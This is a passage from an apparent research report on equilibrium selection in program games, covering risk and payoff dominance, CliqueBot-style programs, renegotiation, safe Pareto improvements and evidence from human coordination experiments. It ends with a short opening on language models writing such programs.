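Oesterheld and colleagues show that two thresholds form an equilibrium exactly when they are equal and between 0 and 1, or when both are at most 0. With a common threshold θ between 0 and 1, both policies cooperate with probability θ and each player earns 2θ. There are still infinitely many equilibria, including mutual defection, but all give the players equal payoffs. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium at θ = 1.

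Risk dominance gives no such answer. The table compares thresholds two at a time, as if no others were available.

| Thresholds compared | Loss from leaving the higher one alone | Loss from leaving the lower one alone | Risk-dominant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

These comparisons form a cycle. When two thresholds are close, the lower one is safer, because the player with the higher threshold cooperates more often. When they are far apart, neither player cooperates much if they choose different thresholds, and the comparison favors the higher threshold because the players gain more by matching there.

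Oesterheld and colleagues prove that payoff dominance selects a unique pair of payoffs under certain conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each move must have a fixed effect on each player's payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma here. The measure of difference must treat the players symmetrically and be lowest for copies, and a large difference must reveal almost nothing about how the other policy will act. Both players then earn the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates, because a player who earned less could gain by copying the other's policy. If a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists, both players do at least as well in it as in any other equilibrium.

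The result depends on the measure. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which states that any outcome giving both players at least their threat points is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. To sustain an unequal outcome, for example, a measure can assign 0 to one particular pair of policies and 1 to every other pair, much like CliqueBot's comparison of texts. Whoever supplies the measure therefore influences which outcomes the players can reach.

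Learning does not always lead to the best of these equilibria either. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with random policies and repeatedly trained each to respond as well as possible to the other, the policies generally ended in mutual defection. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after pretraining that taught them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against randomly generated policies.

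## Choosing among programs that divide the gains unequally

Players who agree to cooperate may still disagree about who should gain more. By the folk theorem, a program game can have many efficient equilibria, and moving from one to another makes one player better off and the other worse off. Payoff dominance can't choose between them, because neither gives both players more.

Risk dominance can select among programs that divide the gains unequally. If programs cooperate only with their copies and otherwise all fall back to the same default, it favours the division with the largest product of gains, known as the Nash bargaining solution. It can favour a different division when programs accept several divisions or carry their own threats. Programs can also renegotiate after a clash, which limits what players lose by disagreeing but leaves them to bargain over the rest. Calculations below are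 original unless a source is named.

### The larger product and the larger total

Suppose two players in a game other than the Prisoner's Dilemma can each submit program A or program B. Each program contains instructions for both players and follows them only if the other player has submitted the same program.

| | Player 2 submits A | Player 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits A** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
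| **Player 1 submits B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, so payoff dominance does not select either one. A has the larger total payoff, 6 compared with 5. But B risk-dominates A, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 3 × 2 = 6 at B and 5 × 1 = 5 at A.

A narrowly fails to risk-dominate. Player 1 should submit A if the chance that player 2 will submit it is above 3/8, and player 2 should submit A if the chance that player 1 will is above 2/3. The thresholds add up to 25/24, and A would risk-dominate if the sum were below 1. Player 2 loses so little by abandoning A that player 1 can't count on player 2 to submit it.

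Ignoring the total makes sense if the two players' payoffs are on different scales. Tripling player 2's payoffs changes none of the incentives, but it raises the totals to 8 for A and 9 for B, so B now has the larger total. The products become 15 and 18, so B's is still larger. If the original payoffs are money, however, the players could do better than B by submitting a program that carries out A and has player 1 pay 1.5 to player 2, which would give them 3.5 and 2.5.

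Players who don't share a selection theory may end up with nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that each player may choose an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Here, player 1 would submit A, player 2 would submit B, and both would get 0.

### Unanimity games and the Nash bargaining solution

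The example is a small unanimity game, where each player names an outcome, which takes effect only if everyone names the same one. Otherwise, all players get fixed disagreement payoffs. Kalai and Samet note in *Unanimity Games and Pareto Optimality* that when those payoffs are zero, every outcome that gives all players a positive payoff is a Nash equilibrium.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the Nash bargaining solution in these games. Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, sets out the argument for two players:

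1. When comparing outcomes x and y, each player expects the other to name one of the two. Naming anything else guarantees disagreement, so other outcomes don't affect the comparison.
2. A player who abandons x alone gets the disagreement payoff and so loses the whole gain from x.
3. The product of the two players' losses at x is therefore the product of their gains, whatever x is compared with.
4. Each outcome thus has a single number, and the one with the highest number risk-dominates all the others.

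The argument requires the players' choices to match exactly, every mismatch to have the same payoffs, and a single outcome to have the highest product. These conditions rule out the cycles that can arise in other games. No other outcome can payoff-dominate the one with the highest product, since an outcome that gave both players more would have a larger product.

Van Damme reports that the wish to reproduce Nash's solution was an important guiding principle for Harsanyi and Selten when they developed their theory, so this agreement with Nash is not independent evidence for the theory.

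If A gave (5, 1) and B gave (1, 5), their products would be equal, so neither program would have the single highest product and the theory would have to treat the players alike. It would select the mixed equilibrium, in which each player submits their preferred program with probability 5/6. Their programs would match only 5 times in 18, and each player's expected payoff would be 5/6, which is less than the 1 a player gets when both submit the other player's preferred program.

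### Versions of CliqueBot with different divisions

The result carries over to programs that work like CliqueBot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, such programs can carry out any division that the folk theorem allows, and both players get 0 if they submit different programs. If each division has one program, choosing a program is the same as naming an outcome in a unanimity game.

Ordinary CliqueBot gives each player 2, for a product of 4. The version in which player 1 cooperates only 60 per cent of the time gives player 1 2.4 and player 2 0.8, for a product of 1.92. More generally, raising player 1's payoff from 2 to 2 + s lowers player 2's to at most 2 − 3s, and (2 + s)(2 − 3s) is below 4 for every positive s. The same holds with the players reversed, so equal division risk-dominates every unequal division.

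This selects a division of the gains but not a particular program text, since differently written CliqueBots with the same division have the same product. Kamijo notes that outcomes tied for the highest product all risk-dominate the remaining outcomes.

The selected division also depends on whether players get their fallback payoff automatically after a mismatch or have to choose it instead of cooperating. Suppose two players divide a dollar and player 1's fallback is worth α. If player 1 gets α after every mismatch and player 2 gets nothing, the product of gains is largest when player 1's share is (1 + α)/2. If α is an outside option that player 1 must choose instead of cooperating, Van Damme reports that player 1 gets the larger of √α and 1/2. At α = 0.49, player 1's share is 0.745 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

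The square root comes from how player 2 forms an initial belief. When α is above 1/4, player 1 names a share x only if the probability that player 2 will agree is above α/x. Player 2 therefore initially assigns probability 1 − α/x to player 1 naming x. Player 2's expected payoff is (1 − x)(1 − α/x), which is largest at x = √α. DefectBot can be an outside option of this kind when reading the other program lowers a player's payoff, because DefectBot earns 0 while a CliqueBot that fails to match earns less.

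### Programs that accept several divisions

A program could accept more than one division to reduce the risk of a mismatch. Kamijo proves that one form of flexibility does not change the result. In the Nash demand game, two players each demand an amount and receive it if their demands are compatible.

Suppose player 1 can demand 5 or 3, player 2 can demand 1 or 2, and both get what they demand unless the demands are 5 and 2, which leave them with nothing. At (5, 1), player 1 would lose 2 by switching to 3, and player 2 would lose 1 by switching to 2. At (3, 2), the corresponding losses are 3 and 1. The products of the losses are therefore 2 and 3, while the products of the gains are 5 and 6, so the difference is 1 in both cases. Kamijo shows that these two differences are always equal, so both products always rank the agreements the same way.

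The ranking can change if compatible programs choose among the divisions that both accept. Suppose each player either insists on their preferred division or accepts both. When both players accept both divisions, their programs choose A with probability r and B otherwise.

| | Player 2 insists on B | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on A** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 3, 2 | 3 + 2r, 2 − r |

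The players reach A when only player 1 insists and B when only player 2 does. At the equilibrium that leads to A, player 1 would lose 2 − 2r by deviating alone and player 2 would lose 1. At the equilibrium that leads to B, the losses are 3 for player 1 and r for player 2. A therefore risk-dominates B when r is below 2/5. Risk dominance favours A when the rule for flexible programs usually chooses B, because player 2 then has little reason to insist on B and player 1 has more reason to insist on A.

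### Programs that carry threats

Players can also change which outcome is risk-dominant by choosing what their programs do after a mismatch. Suppose player 1's programs respond to every mismatch with a move that lowers player 1's payoff by 0.5 and player 2's by 1. The gains from A become 5.5 and 2, with a product of 11, and the gains from B become 3.5 and 3, with a product of 10.5. The threat makes A risk-dominant, even though player 1 carries it out only if the programs don't match. Player 2 could make B risk-dominant again with a threat that lowers player 1's mismatch payoff by a further 1.

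When programs can differ in their threats, mismatches no longer all have the same payoffs, so the argument for the Nash bargaining solution doesn't apply. A selection theory would have to choose the threats as well as the division. This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is both the harshest punishment and the punisher's best move.

### Renegotiating after a clash

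In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) assume that each player chooses the best program given their own beliefs about the other player, which may be wrong. They don't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

In their example, two players can meet in one of three slots. Slot 1 gives them 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If they choose different slots, both get 0. Each player may submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, believing that the other's program will give in. If both do this, they fail to meet.

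A renegotiating program adds a second stage to an ordinary program, which serves as its default:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both defaults ran against each other.
3. It looks up a replacement for that outcome that is at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs have the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they keep the outcome of the defaults.

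In the meeting example, both programs could replace every clash with slot 3. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off whatever the original programs would have done.

Willingness to renegotiate could weaken a player's bargaining position if others punished it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that others won't. When renegotiation fails, the opponent must treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. Under this assumption, renegotiation never lowers a player's payoff. If players also prefer to renegotiate whenever it makes no difference to their expected payoff, they always do so.

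This assumption excludes some possible opponents. A program that cooperates only with the exact text of a default would defect against the renegotiating version, much as RewardBot favours only DefectBot. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, but the rules of a program game allow it.

### The payoff that renegotiation guarantees

The players still have to choose the same replacement. If player 1's program replaces a clash with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, renegotiation fails. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of replacements. If the sets overlap, both programs use the same rule, called a selection function, to pick an efficient outcome from the overlap.

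They show that players can then secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. That minimum is 1 for each player in the meeting example. In the choice between A and B, it is 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, which the programs can achieve by randomizing jointly.

To secure this minimum, each player adds outcomes to their set that raise the other player's payoff only up to the other's own minimum, or do not raise it if it is already that high. Each player's set must depend on the other player's program, because if player 1 always accepted slot 3, the selection function might select it even when player 2 would have accepted something better for player 1.

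The guarantee again requires players to be certain that others won't punish renegotiation. They must also be certain that if they add these outcomes, others will respond only by adding outcomes of the same kind. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that these additions give others no reason to hold out for more, whereas more generous ones might. The selection function must also satisfy a consistency condition. If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the function's original choice, its new choice must not make anyone worse off. Finally, players must prefer larger sets when their expected payoff is the same.

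In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the guarantee gives a player no more than mutual defection would. It is efficient for one player to cooperate while the other defects, because any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector. The lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore −1, which is worse than mutual defection. If we consider only the efficient outcomes that a program equilibrium can sustain, the lowest payoff is 0, the same as mutual defection.

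### Agreeing on the selection function

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing a selection function does not bring the bargaining problem back, even though one function could favour player 1 and another player 2. Suppose the players planned to use a function that would pick outcome x. If they switch to another function, they can shrink their sets until x is the only outcome in the overlap, and any function must then pick x. Since every function allows the same outcomes, a player has no reason to refuse the other's proposal.

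The proof shows that the same outcomes remain available. DiGiovanni and colleagues make the further assumption, which they call reasonable, that players would expect each outcome to be equally likely under every function. They also acknowledge that agreeing on the function is still a pure coordination problem, like agreeing on the programming language in which programs compare their texts. The players don't care which function they use as long as they all use the same one.

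Bargaining above the guaranteed minimum remains unresolved. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can end up only slightly above it, regardless of the number of renegotiation rounds. Each player may offer only tiny improvements until the last round because they expect the other to concede almost everything then. If both reason this way, each round helps both players a little, but they miss most of the possible gain.

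Renegotiation can also change which programs the players choose in the first place. Suppose everyone knows that a clash between A and B will end at the guaranteed minimum of (3, 1):

| | Player 2 submits A | Player 2 submits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits A** | 5, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 submits B** | 3, 1 | 3, 2 |

With renegotiation, player 1 never does worse by submitting A, and player 2 never does worse by submitting B. If they submit these programs, they get (3, 1). Without renegotiation, risk dominance selected B, which gives (3, 2). Renegotiation makes neither player worse off for any given pair of defaults, but player 2 can still lose if the option to renegotiate changes the defaults.

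### Improvements that preserve the incentives

Other researchers have recently tried to improve a game without changing how people would play it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) starts with players who can make binding joint commitments but disagree about what would happen without a commitment. If player 1 expects A and player 2 expects B, player 1 will demand at least 5 and player 2 at least 2. They can't agree on a division because the available total is only 6.

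Their solution is a token game. The players first commit to actions that depend on which labels are chosen, then choose the labels, which have no other effect. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original and give each player at least as much in every case. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments to destroy some of one's own payoff, to pay the other player, and to exchange payments with an outsider, as in an insurance contract.

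Payments between the players make such an improvement possible for A and B. If both name A, they carry out A as before. If both name B, they carry out A and player 1 pays 1 to player 2. If they name different programs, they carry out A with probability 5/12, and player 2 then pays 1 to player 1. With probability 7/12, they get nothing.

| | Player 2 names A | Player 2 names B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names A** | 5, 1 | 2.5, 0 |
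| **Player 1 names B** | 2.5, 0 | 4, 2 |

Each of player 1's payoffs is now half the original plus 2.5, and player 2's payoffs are unchanged. Neither player's incentives have changed, so B still risk-dominates A and payoff dominance still doesn't rank them. But player 1 now gets 4 at B instead of 3, at no loss to player 2. Without payments, A and B are both efficient, so a token game of this kind must leave their payoffs the same. This also fixes the payoffs for a mismatch, so no such game could improve on the original.

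The method assumes that people play games with the same structure in corresponding ways. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, states this as a formal assumption for games without strictly dominated actions. Risk dominance and payoff dominance both satisfy it here, but a team that maximizes its members' total payoff might not. Such a team would choose A in the original game, where A's total is 6 and B's is 5. In the token game both totals are 6, so it might choose B and leave player 1 with 4 instead of 5.

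Where the assumption holds, someone can rank two games without knowing which equilibrium the players will choose in either. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops this idea for a person who decides which game others will play, and suggests using it to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria. In the example above, that person could recommend the token game without favoring A or B, but the players would still have to choose between (5, 1) and (4, 2).

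## How people choose among coordination equilibria

Economists have tested theories of equilibrium selection by paying people to play coordination games. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts the results reliably. People are more likely to play their part of the efficient equilibrium when doing so requires less confidence that the other players will play theirs, but groups playing games with identical payoffs can still end up at opposite equilibria.

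Participants in these experiments chose moves, not programs, but some of the games have exactly the same incentives as a choice between two programs. One well-known stag hunt is equivalent to choosing between CliqueBot and DefectBot at a reading cost of 1.6, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be equivalent to choosing between the ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot. These equivalences, and the other calculations connecting the experiments to programs, are original to this report.

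### Minimum effort in large groups and pairs

The best-known evidence of coordination failure comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*).

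If everyone chooses effort 7, each player earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses effort 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10. Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium at any effort level, and the equilibrium at 7 payoff-dominates the rest.

Groups of 14 to 16 played for ten rounds and were normally told only the group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but 72 per cent of the players reached the lowest possible effort within ten rounds. When people played in pairs and kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest possible effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend.

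The payoffs explain part of this difference. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 earns 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. If players choose only between these two efforts, a player should choose 7 when the chance that all the others do so is above one half. In a pair, the other player has to be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 has to be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

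This doesn't explain why fixed pairs did so much better than changing pairs. Crawford suggests that players in fixed pairs chose partly to influence what their partner would do later, while players in the other treatments used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do. Someone who submits a program once has no later rounds to influence.

In another treatment, the experimenters removed the cost of effort. Choosing 7 then never earned less than any other choice, just as CliqueBot never earns less than DefectBot when reading is free and they are the only two programs. Although the same groups had just played the costly version, 84 per cent of players chose 7 immediately, and 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, high effort became risky again, and 84 per cent of players fell to the lowest effort within five rounds despite their groups' recent success.

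*When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, reports that other researchers have repeated the large-group result with as few as six players. But it also describes several changes that make coordination failure less common. Goeree and Holt, for example, found more coordination on the best equilibrium when effort cost less, and Brandts and Cooper found more when the best equilibrium paid more. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

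### Stag hunts with and without messages

Stag hunts are closer to two-player program games. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which two players received 1,000 points each if both chose a risky action. A player who chose the safe action received 800 whatever the other did, and a player who chose the risky action alone received nothing. A player therefore did better on average by choosing the risky action only if the chance that the other would choose it too was more than 80 per cent. Players changed partners between rounds, and without communication they chose the safe action in the great majority of cases.

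Russell Cooper and colleagues then let players send messages before choosing. Play always reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium when both players could send a message, but not always when only one could. This is probably because a player who sends a message but receives none still has to guess whether the other believed it.

Aumann's objection to promises doesn't apply here, just as it doesn't apply to the choice between CliqueBot and DefectBot, because a player who plays safe gets 800 whatever the other player does. The experiment supports the earlier argument that players could use messages to agree on CliqueBot even if reading it is costly. Messages are less useful when the sender has a strong reason to break a promise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness used for comparison, players usually said they would cooperate but rarely did.

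When Russell Cooper and colleagues added a cooperative strategy to a coordination game, messages from one player made the payoff-dominant equilibrium more common, but messages from both players did not always reduce coordination failures.

Earlier experiments by the same team, reported in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), tested whether a strategy that nobody has a reason to use can still affect the outcome. Players chose among two stag-hunt actions and a dominated cooperative action. They mostly avoided the dominated action, but changing its payoffs could change which equilibrium they reached.

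Ross and colleagues found this consistent with a modified tracing procedure in which players initially think the opponent may be cooperative. Adding RewardBot, which nobody had a reason to submit, similarly changed the best reply to a uniform prior. People can also be sensitive to useless alternatives, so this sensitivity is not just a technical fault in the theory.

### The cost of choosing wrongly

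Risk dominance depends only on the ratio between losses, so their size doesn't affect it. In an experiment published in 2001, Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck tested whether size affects how people play. They used three stag hunts in which a player had to be 80 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag to justify doing the same.

| Payoff each when both hunt hare | Loss from leaving stag alone | Loss from leaving hare alone |
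|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 |

In all three of the experiment's games, hunting stag together paid 45 and hunting it alone paid nothing. A separate group of 64 participants played each game for 75 rounds with randomly chosen partners. Devetag and Ortmann report that larger losses made people respond more strongly to their beliefs and converge faster.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compiles data from earlier experiments, in which play in the first two games diverged within eight rounds. In the game with the largest losses, the share of players hunting stag fell from 53 per cent in the first round to 31 per cent in the eighth. In the middle game, it fell from 70 to 55 per cent.

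The sum of the two losses in a game measures how strongly payoffs respond to the other player's behaviour. For CliqueBot with a reading cost of c, the losses are 2 − c and c, which sum to 2. A higher reading cost therefore raises the confidence a player needs but doesn't weaken the incentive to respond to beliefs. For the ε-grounded FairBot the sum is 2 − 2ε, so making the program more exploitable both raises the confidence needed and weakens the incentive. If people react to programs as they did to stag hunts, they will learn which choice is better more slowly when ε is large.

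In a study published in 2003, Schmidt, Shupp, Walker and Ostrom varied risk dominance and payoff dominance separately in four stag hunts. Devetag and Ortmann report in their survey that people responded to changes in risk dominance but not payoff dominance. They add that other experiments contradict this result and that Schmidt and colleagues measured the two criteria in a nonstandard way.

Overall, Schmidt and colleagues' participants chose the payoff-dominant action more often than not, but this could change with experience. In one game, hunting stag, the payoff-dominant action, required 75 per cent confidence that the other player would do the same. The share of participants who hunted stag in that game fell from 47 per cent in the first round to 20 per cent in the eighth.

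### What predicts efficient play

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data on 970 people from eight stag-hunt experiments. They measured the safety of hunting stag by the size of its basin of attraction, which is how likely the other player can be to hunt hare before stag stops being a best response. The basin's size is 1 minus the confidence needed to hunt stag, which makes it 1/8 in Aumann's example. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 1/2. For CliqueBot, the basin is the share of starting populations from which it takes over from DefectBot.

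People chose stag more often when its basin of attraction was larger, and this relationship strengthened with experience. In a game where stag had the same basin as in Aumann's game, 52 per cent chose it in the first round and nobody did in the eighth. But efficient play did not require risk dominance. In games where stag was not risk-dominant, some sessions reached 100 per cent stag by the eighth round, while others reached zero.

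These experiments differed in more than their payoffs, and most had basins between 1/5 and 1/3. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with a wider range of basins. In the main treatment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. In all 16 games, each player earned 90 points if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. The table shows the percentage who hunted stag in the last round, in bold where stag was risk-dominant.

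| Loss from leaving stag alone | Loss from leaving hare alone: 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| **25** | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| **45** | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| **65** | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

The losses affected choices in the expected directions, but a majority did not always choose stag when it was risk-dominant. Only 40 per cent hunted stag when the losses were 45 and 40, although stag was risk-dominant. Half hunted stag when the losses were 5 and 20, although hare was risk-dominant by a wide margin. Sessions of the same game also differed greatly. When the losses were 65 and 50, the share hunting stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

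We would expect a gradual response if people start with different degrees of confidence that the other player will choose stag. Lowering the confidence needed for stag from 60 to 40 per cent would then change the choices only of people whose confidence lies in between. Risk dominance treats everyone as if their confidence were exactly 50 per cent, so it predicts a sudden change that doesn't occur.

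Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the departures from the theory. In a second treatment, points determined a player's percentage chance of winning $35 instead of an amount of money, so every extra point had the same value even to a risk-averse player. Choices differed significantly from the main treatment in only three of the 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. Risk aversion can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant, as Pease and Whitmeyer's example showed, but it had little effect at these stakes.

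Whether people played one game or many mattered more. Dal Bó and colleagues had another 134 people each play only one of two games from the table, and stag was more common in both than when people played all 16. In the game with losses of 25 and 40, hare was risk-dominant, and stag had fallen to 20 per cent in the 16-game experiment. When people played only this game, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels. This may be because uncertainty about others matters more when a decision is complicated. If so, people choosing from a large library of programs might be more cautious than the results from a single stag hunt suggest.

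### Stag hunts that match a reading cost

Subtracting 800 from every payoff in Russell Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt and dividing by 500 gives the matrix for CliqueBot and DefectBot with a reading cost of 1.6. The risky action corresponds to CliqueBot and the safe action to DefectBot. Neither step changes the players' incentives.

Several other games in Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data have the same form, because the safe action pays a fixed amount. The table gives each game's equivalent reading cost and how many people chose the action corresponding to CliqueBot.

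| Equivalent reading cost | Confidence needed | Participants | Cooperative choice, round 1 | Cooperative choice, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| 1.375 | 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% |

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory selects cooperation in all five games because it gives priority to payoff dominance. Risk dominance selects cooperation only in the first game, with a tie in the second. People cooperated more than risk dominance predicts at costs of 1.375 and 1.5, but at 1.6 most had stopped cooperating by the eighth round, contrary to Harsanyi and Selten's theory.

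If the participants were maximizing their expected earnings, the 60 per cent who cooperated in the first round at a cost of 1.5 must each have been at least 75 per cent sure that the other player would cooperate, so they can't all have started from a 50–50 belief. Some of that confidence was misplaced, since the other 40 per cent chose the safe action.

First-round play is more relevant to someone who submits a program once, against an unfamiliar opponent. Later rounds better represent a population whose members can replace their programs after seeing the results.

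The evidence is thinnest at low reading costs, where only ten people played a game of this form. The game with the largest basin in the 16-game experiment adds a little evidence. It required about the same confidence as a reading cost of 0.47, and 97 per cent chose stag in the last round. But its payoffs differ slightly in form, because a hare hunter earned less if the other player hunted stag.

### Conditional cooperation in a repeated game

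Players can also make cooperation conditional when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. A player using the grim strategy cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. If the only other strategy available is to defect in every round, player 1's expected total payoffs are as follows.

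| | Player 2 uses grim | Player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses grim** | 2/(1 − δ) | −1 |
| **Player 1 always defects** | 3 | 0 |

Two grim players earn 2 in every round. A player who always defects against a grim player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the grim player loses 1 in the first round and then defects.

1. Cooperation is an equilibrium if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, which requires δ to be at least 1/3.
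2. A player who leaves cooperation alone loses 2/(1 − δ) − 3, and a player who leaves permanent defection alone loses 1. Cooperation is risk-dominant if the first loss is larger, which requires δ above 1/2.
3. Setting the expected payoffs of the two strategies equal shows that a player should use grim if the probability that the other does is above (1 − δ)/(2δ).

When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium but permanent defection risk-dominates it. At δ = 0.4, for example, a player needs to be 75 per cent sure that the other will use grim for grim to be the better choice.

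In a 2018 meta-analysis of experiments from fifteen articles, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared these criteria with behaviour. According to a summary by Dal Bó and colleagues, first-round cooperation was low when grim was not risk-dominant and didn't seem to depend on the size of grim's basin. When grim was risk-dominant, cooperation increased with the size of its basin.

For the payoffs used here, this suggests that raising δ above 1/3 would do little by itself, but cooperation should become more common as δ rises above 1/2. The risk-dominance threshold is therefore the more useful of the two, though passing it doesn't ensure that most people will cooperate.

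The pattern resembles the one in the 16-game experiment more than the one in stag hunts played on their own, where many people hunted stag even when it was not risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that complexity could explain this too, because players in a repeated game have to weigh an immediate gain against later losses.

### The same incentives with the ε-grounded FairBot

The ε-grounded FairBot presents almost the same decision in a single round. Multiplying the repeated-game payoffs by 1 − δ gives the following matrix.

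| | Player 2 uses grim | Player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses grim** | 2 | −(1 − δ) |
| **Player 1 always defects** | 3(1 − δ) | 0 |

If ε = 1 − δ, these payoffs are the same as those for choosing between the ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot. Cooperation can be an equilibrium up to ε = 2/3, which corresponds to δ = 1/3. The risk-dominance threshold is 1/2 for both ε and δ. At ε = 0.1, the equivalent repeated game lasts ten rounds on average.

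Tit for tat earns as much as grim against these opponents, so the same matrix applies to it. Oesterheld's comparison of the FairBot with tit for tat therefore also applies to the players' incentives when the alternative is permanent defection.

If people choose programs the way they choose strategies in a repeated game, few will submit the FairBot when ε is between 1/2 and 2/3, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there. Cooperation should become more common as ε falls below 1/2. But someone who has submitted a FairBot can't watch their opponent and change their mind, as players in a repeated game can. People who submit a FairBot also choose ε, whereas players in a repeated game take δ as given.

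The comparison does not extend to CliqueBot, DUPOC or PrudentBot when reading code is free. Grim has to cooperate once before it can discover that its opponent always defects. The other three programs read the opponent's code before they move, so they defect against such an opponent from the start and lose nothing. The minimum-effort treatment without effort costs is a closer human parallel, and nearly everyone in it chose the efficient action.

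### Agreeing on a program text

A theory that ignores names can only tell players to choose at random among incompatible CliqueBots, but people can use the names.

Crawford also describes a second set of experiments, in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of nine choose numbers from 1 to 7. Players earned more the closer their number was to the group's median. In one treatment, every number paid the same if the whole group chose it. Crawford reports that players appeared to use the numbers themselves to coordinate. If programmers recognize one CliqueBot text as the standard version, they might coordinate on it in the same way.

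But the task was easier than matching program texts. Everyone saw the same seven numbers and learned the median after every round. A player who missed the median by one still received most of the payoff, whereas a CliqueBot that differs from its opponent by one character gets none of the gains from cooperation. Programmers working separately may not know which versions the others are considering.

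Other treatments in the same experiments suggest that the first convention to appear can last even when a better one is available. Players earned more when the median was higher, but groups nearly always settled at the first round's median. The same could happen if programmers had adopted an inconvenient CliqueBot text and all relied on others using it. They would then have to switch to a better program together, unless the new program also cooperated with the old one.

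Coordinating on a text also becomes harder with more players. Suppose 15 players can submit either the same CliqueBot or DefectBot, and all must submit CliqueBot for anyone to cooperate. If full cooperation pays 2 and reading costs 0.2, CliqueBot is worth submitting when there is at least a 10 per cent chance that the other 14 all submit it. If they choose independently, each must be about 85 per cent likely to do so. With two players, a 10 per cent chance that the other submits CliqueBot is enough. The collapse of effort in large groups therefore suggests that costly programs that require everyone to match are risky there, even when the same programs would be fairly safe for a pair.

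Participants in all these experiments also knew the payoffs from each combination of choices, but someone who writes a program may not. Two people can both intend to cooperate and still receive nothing because one made a programming mistake or because DUPOC could not find a proof. A player deciding whether to pay a reading cost must therefore estimate the probability that the two programs will cooperate, which can be much lower than the probability that the other player wants them to.

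## How language models write programs and choose equilibria

Researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write programs for program games and choose moves in stag hunts. When one model wrote programs under three sets of instructions, which set did best in the long run depended on the game. In stag hunts, several models chose the better-paying equilibrium most of the time.

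None of these experiments shows whether a model prefers a cooperative program because it yields a higher payoff, because it is safe, or because it resembles a well-known strategy from the model's training data. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

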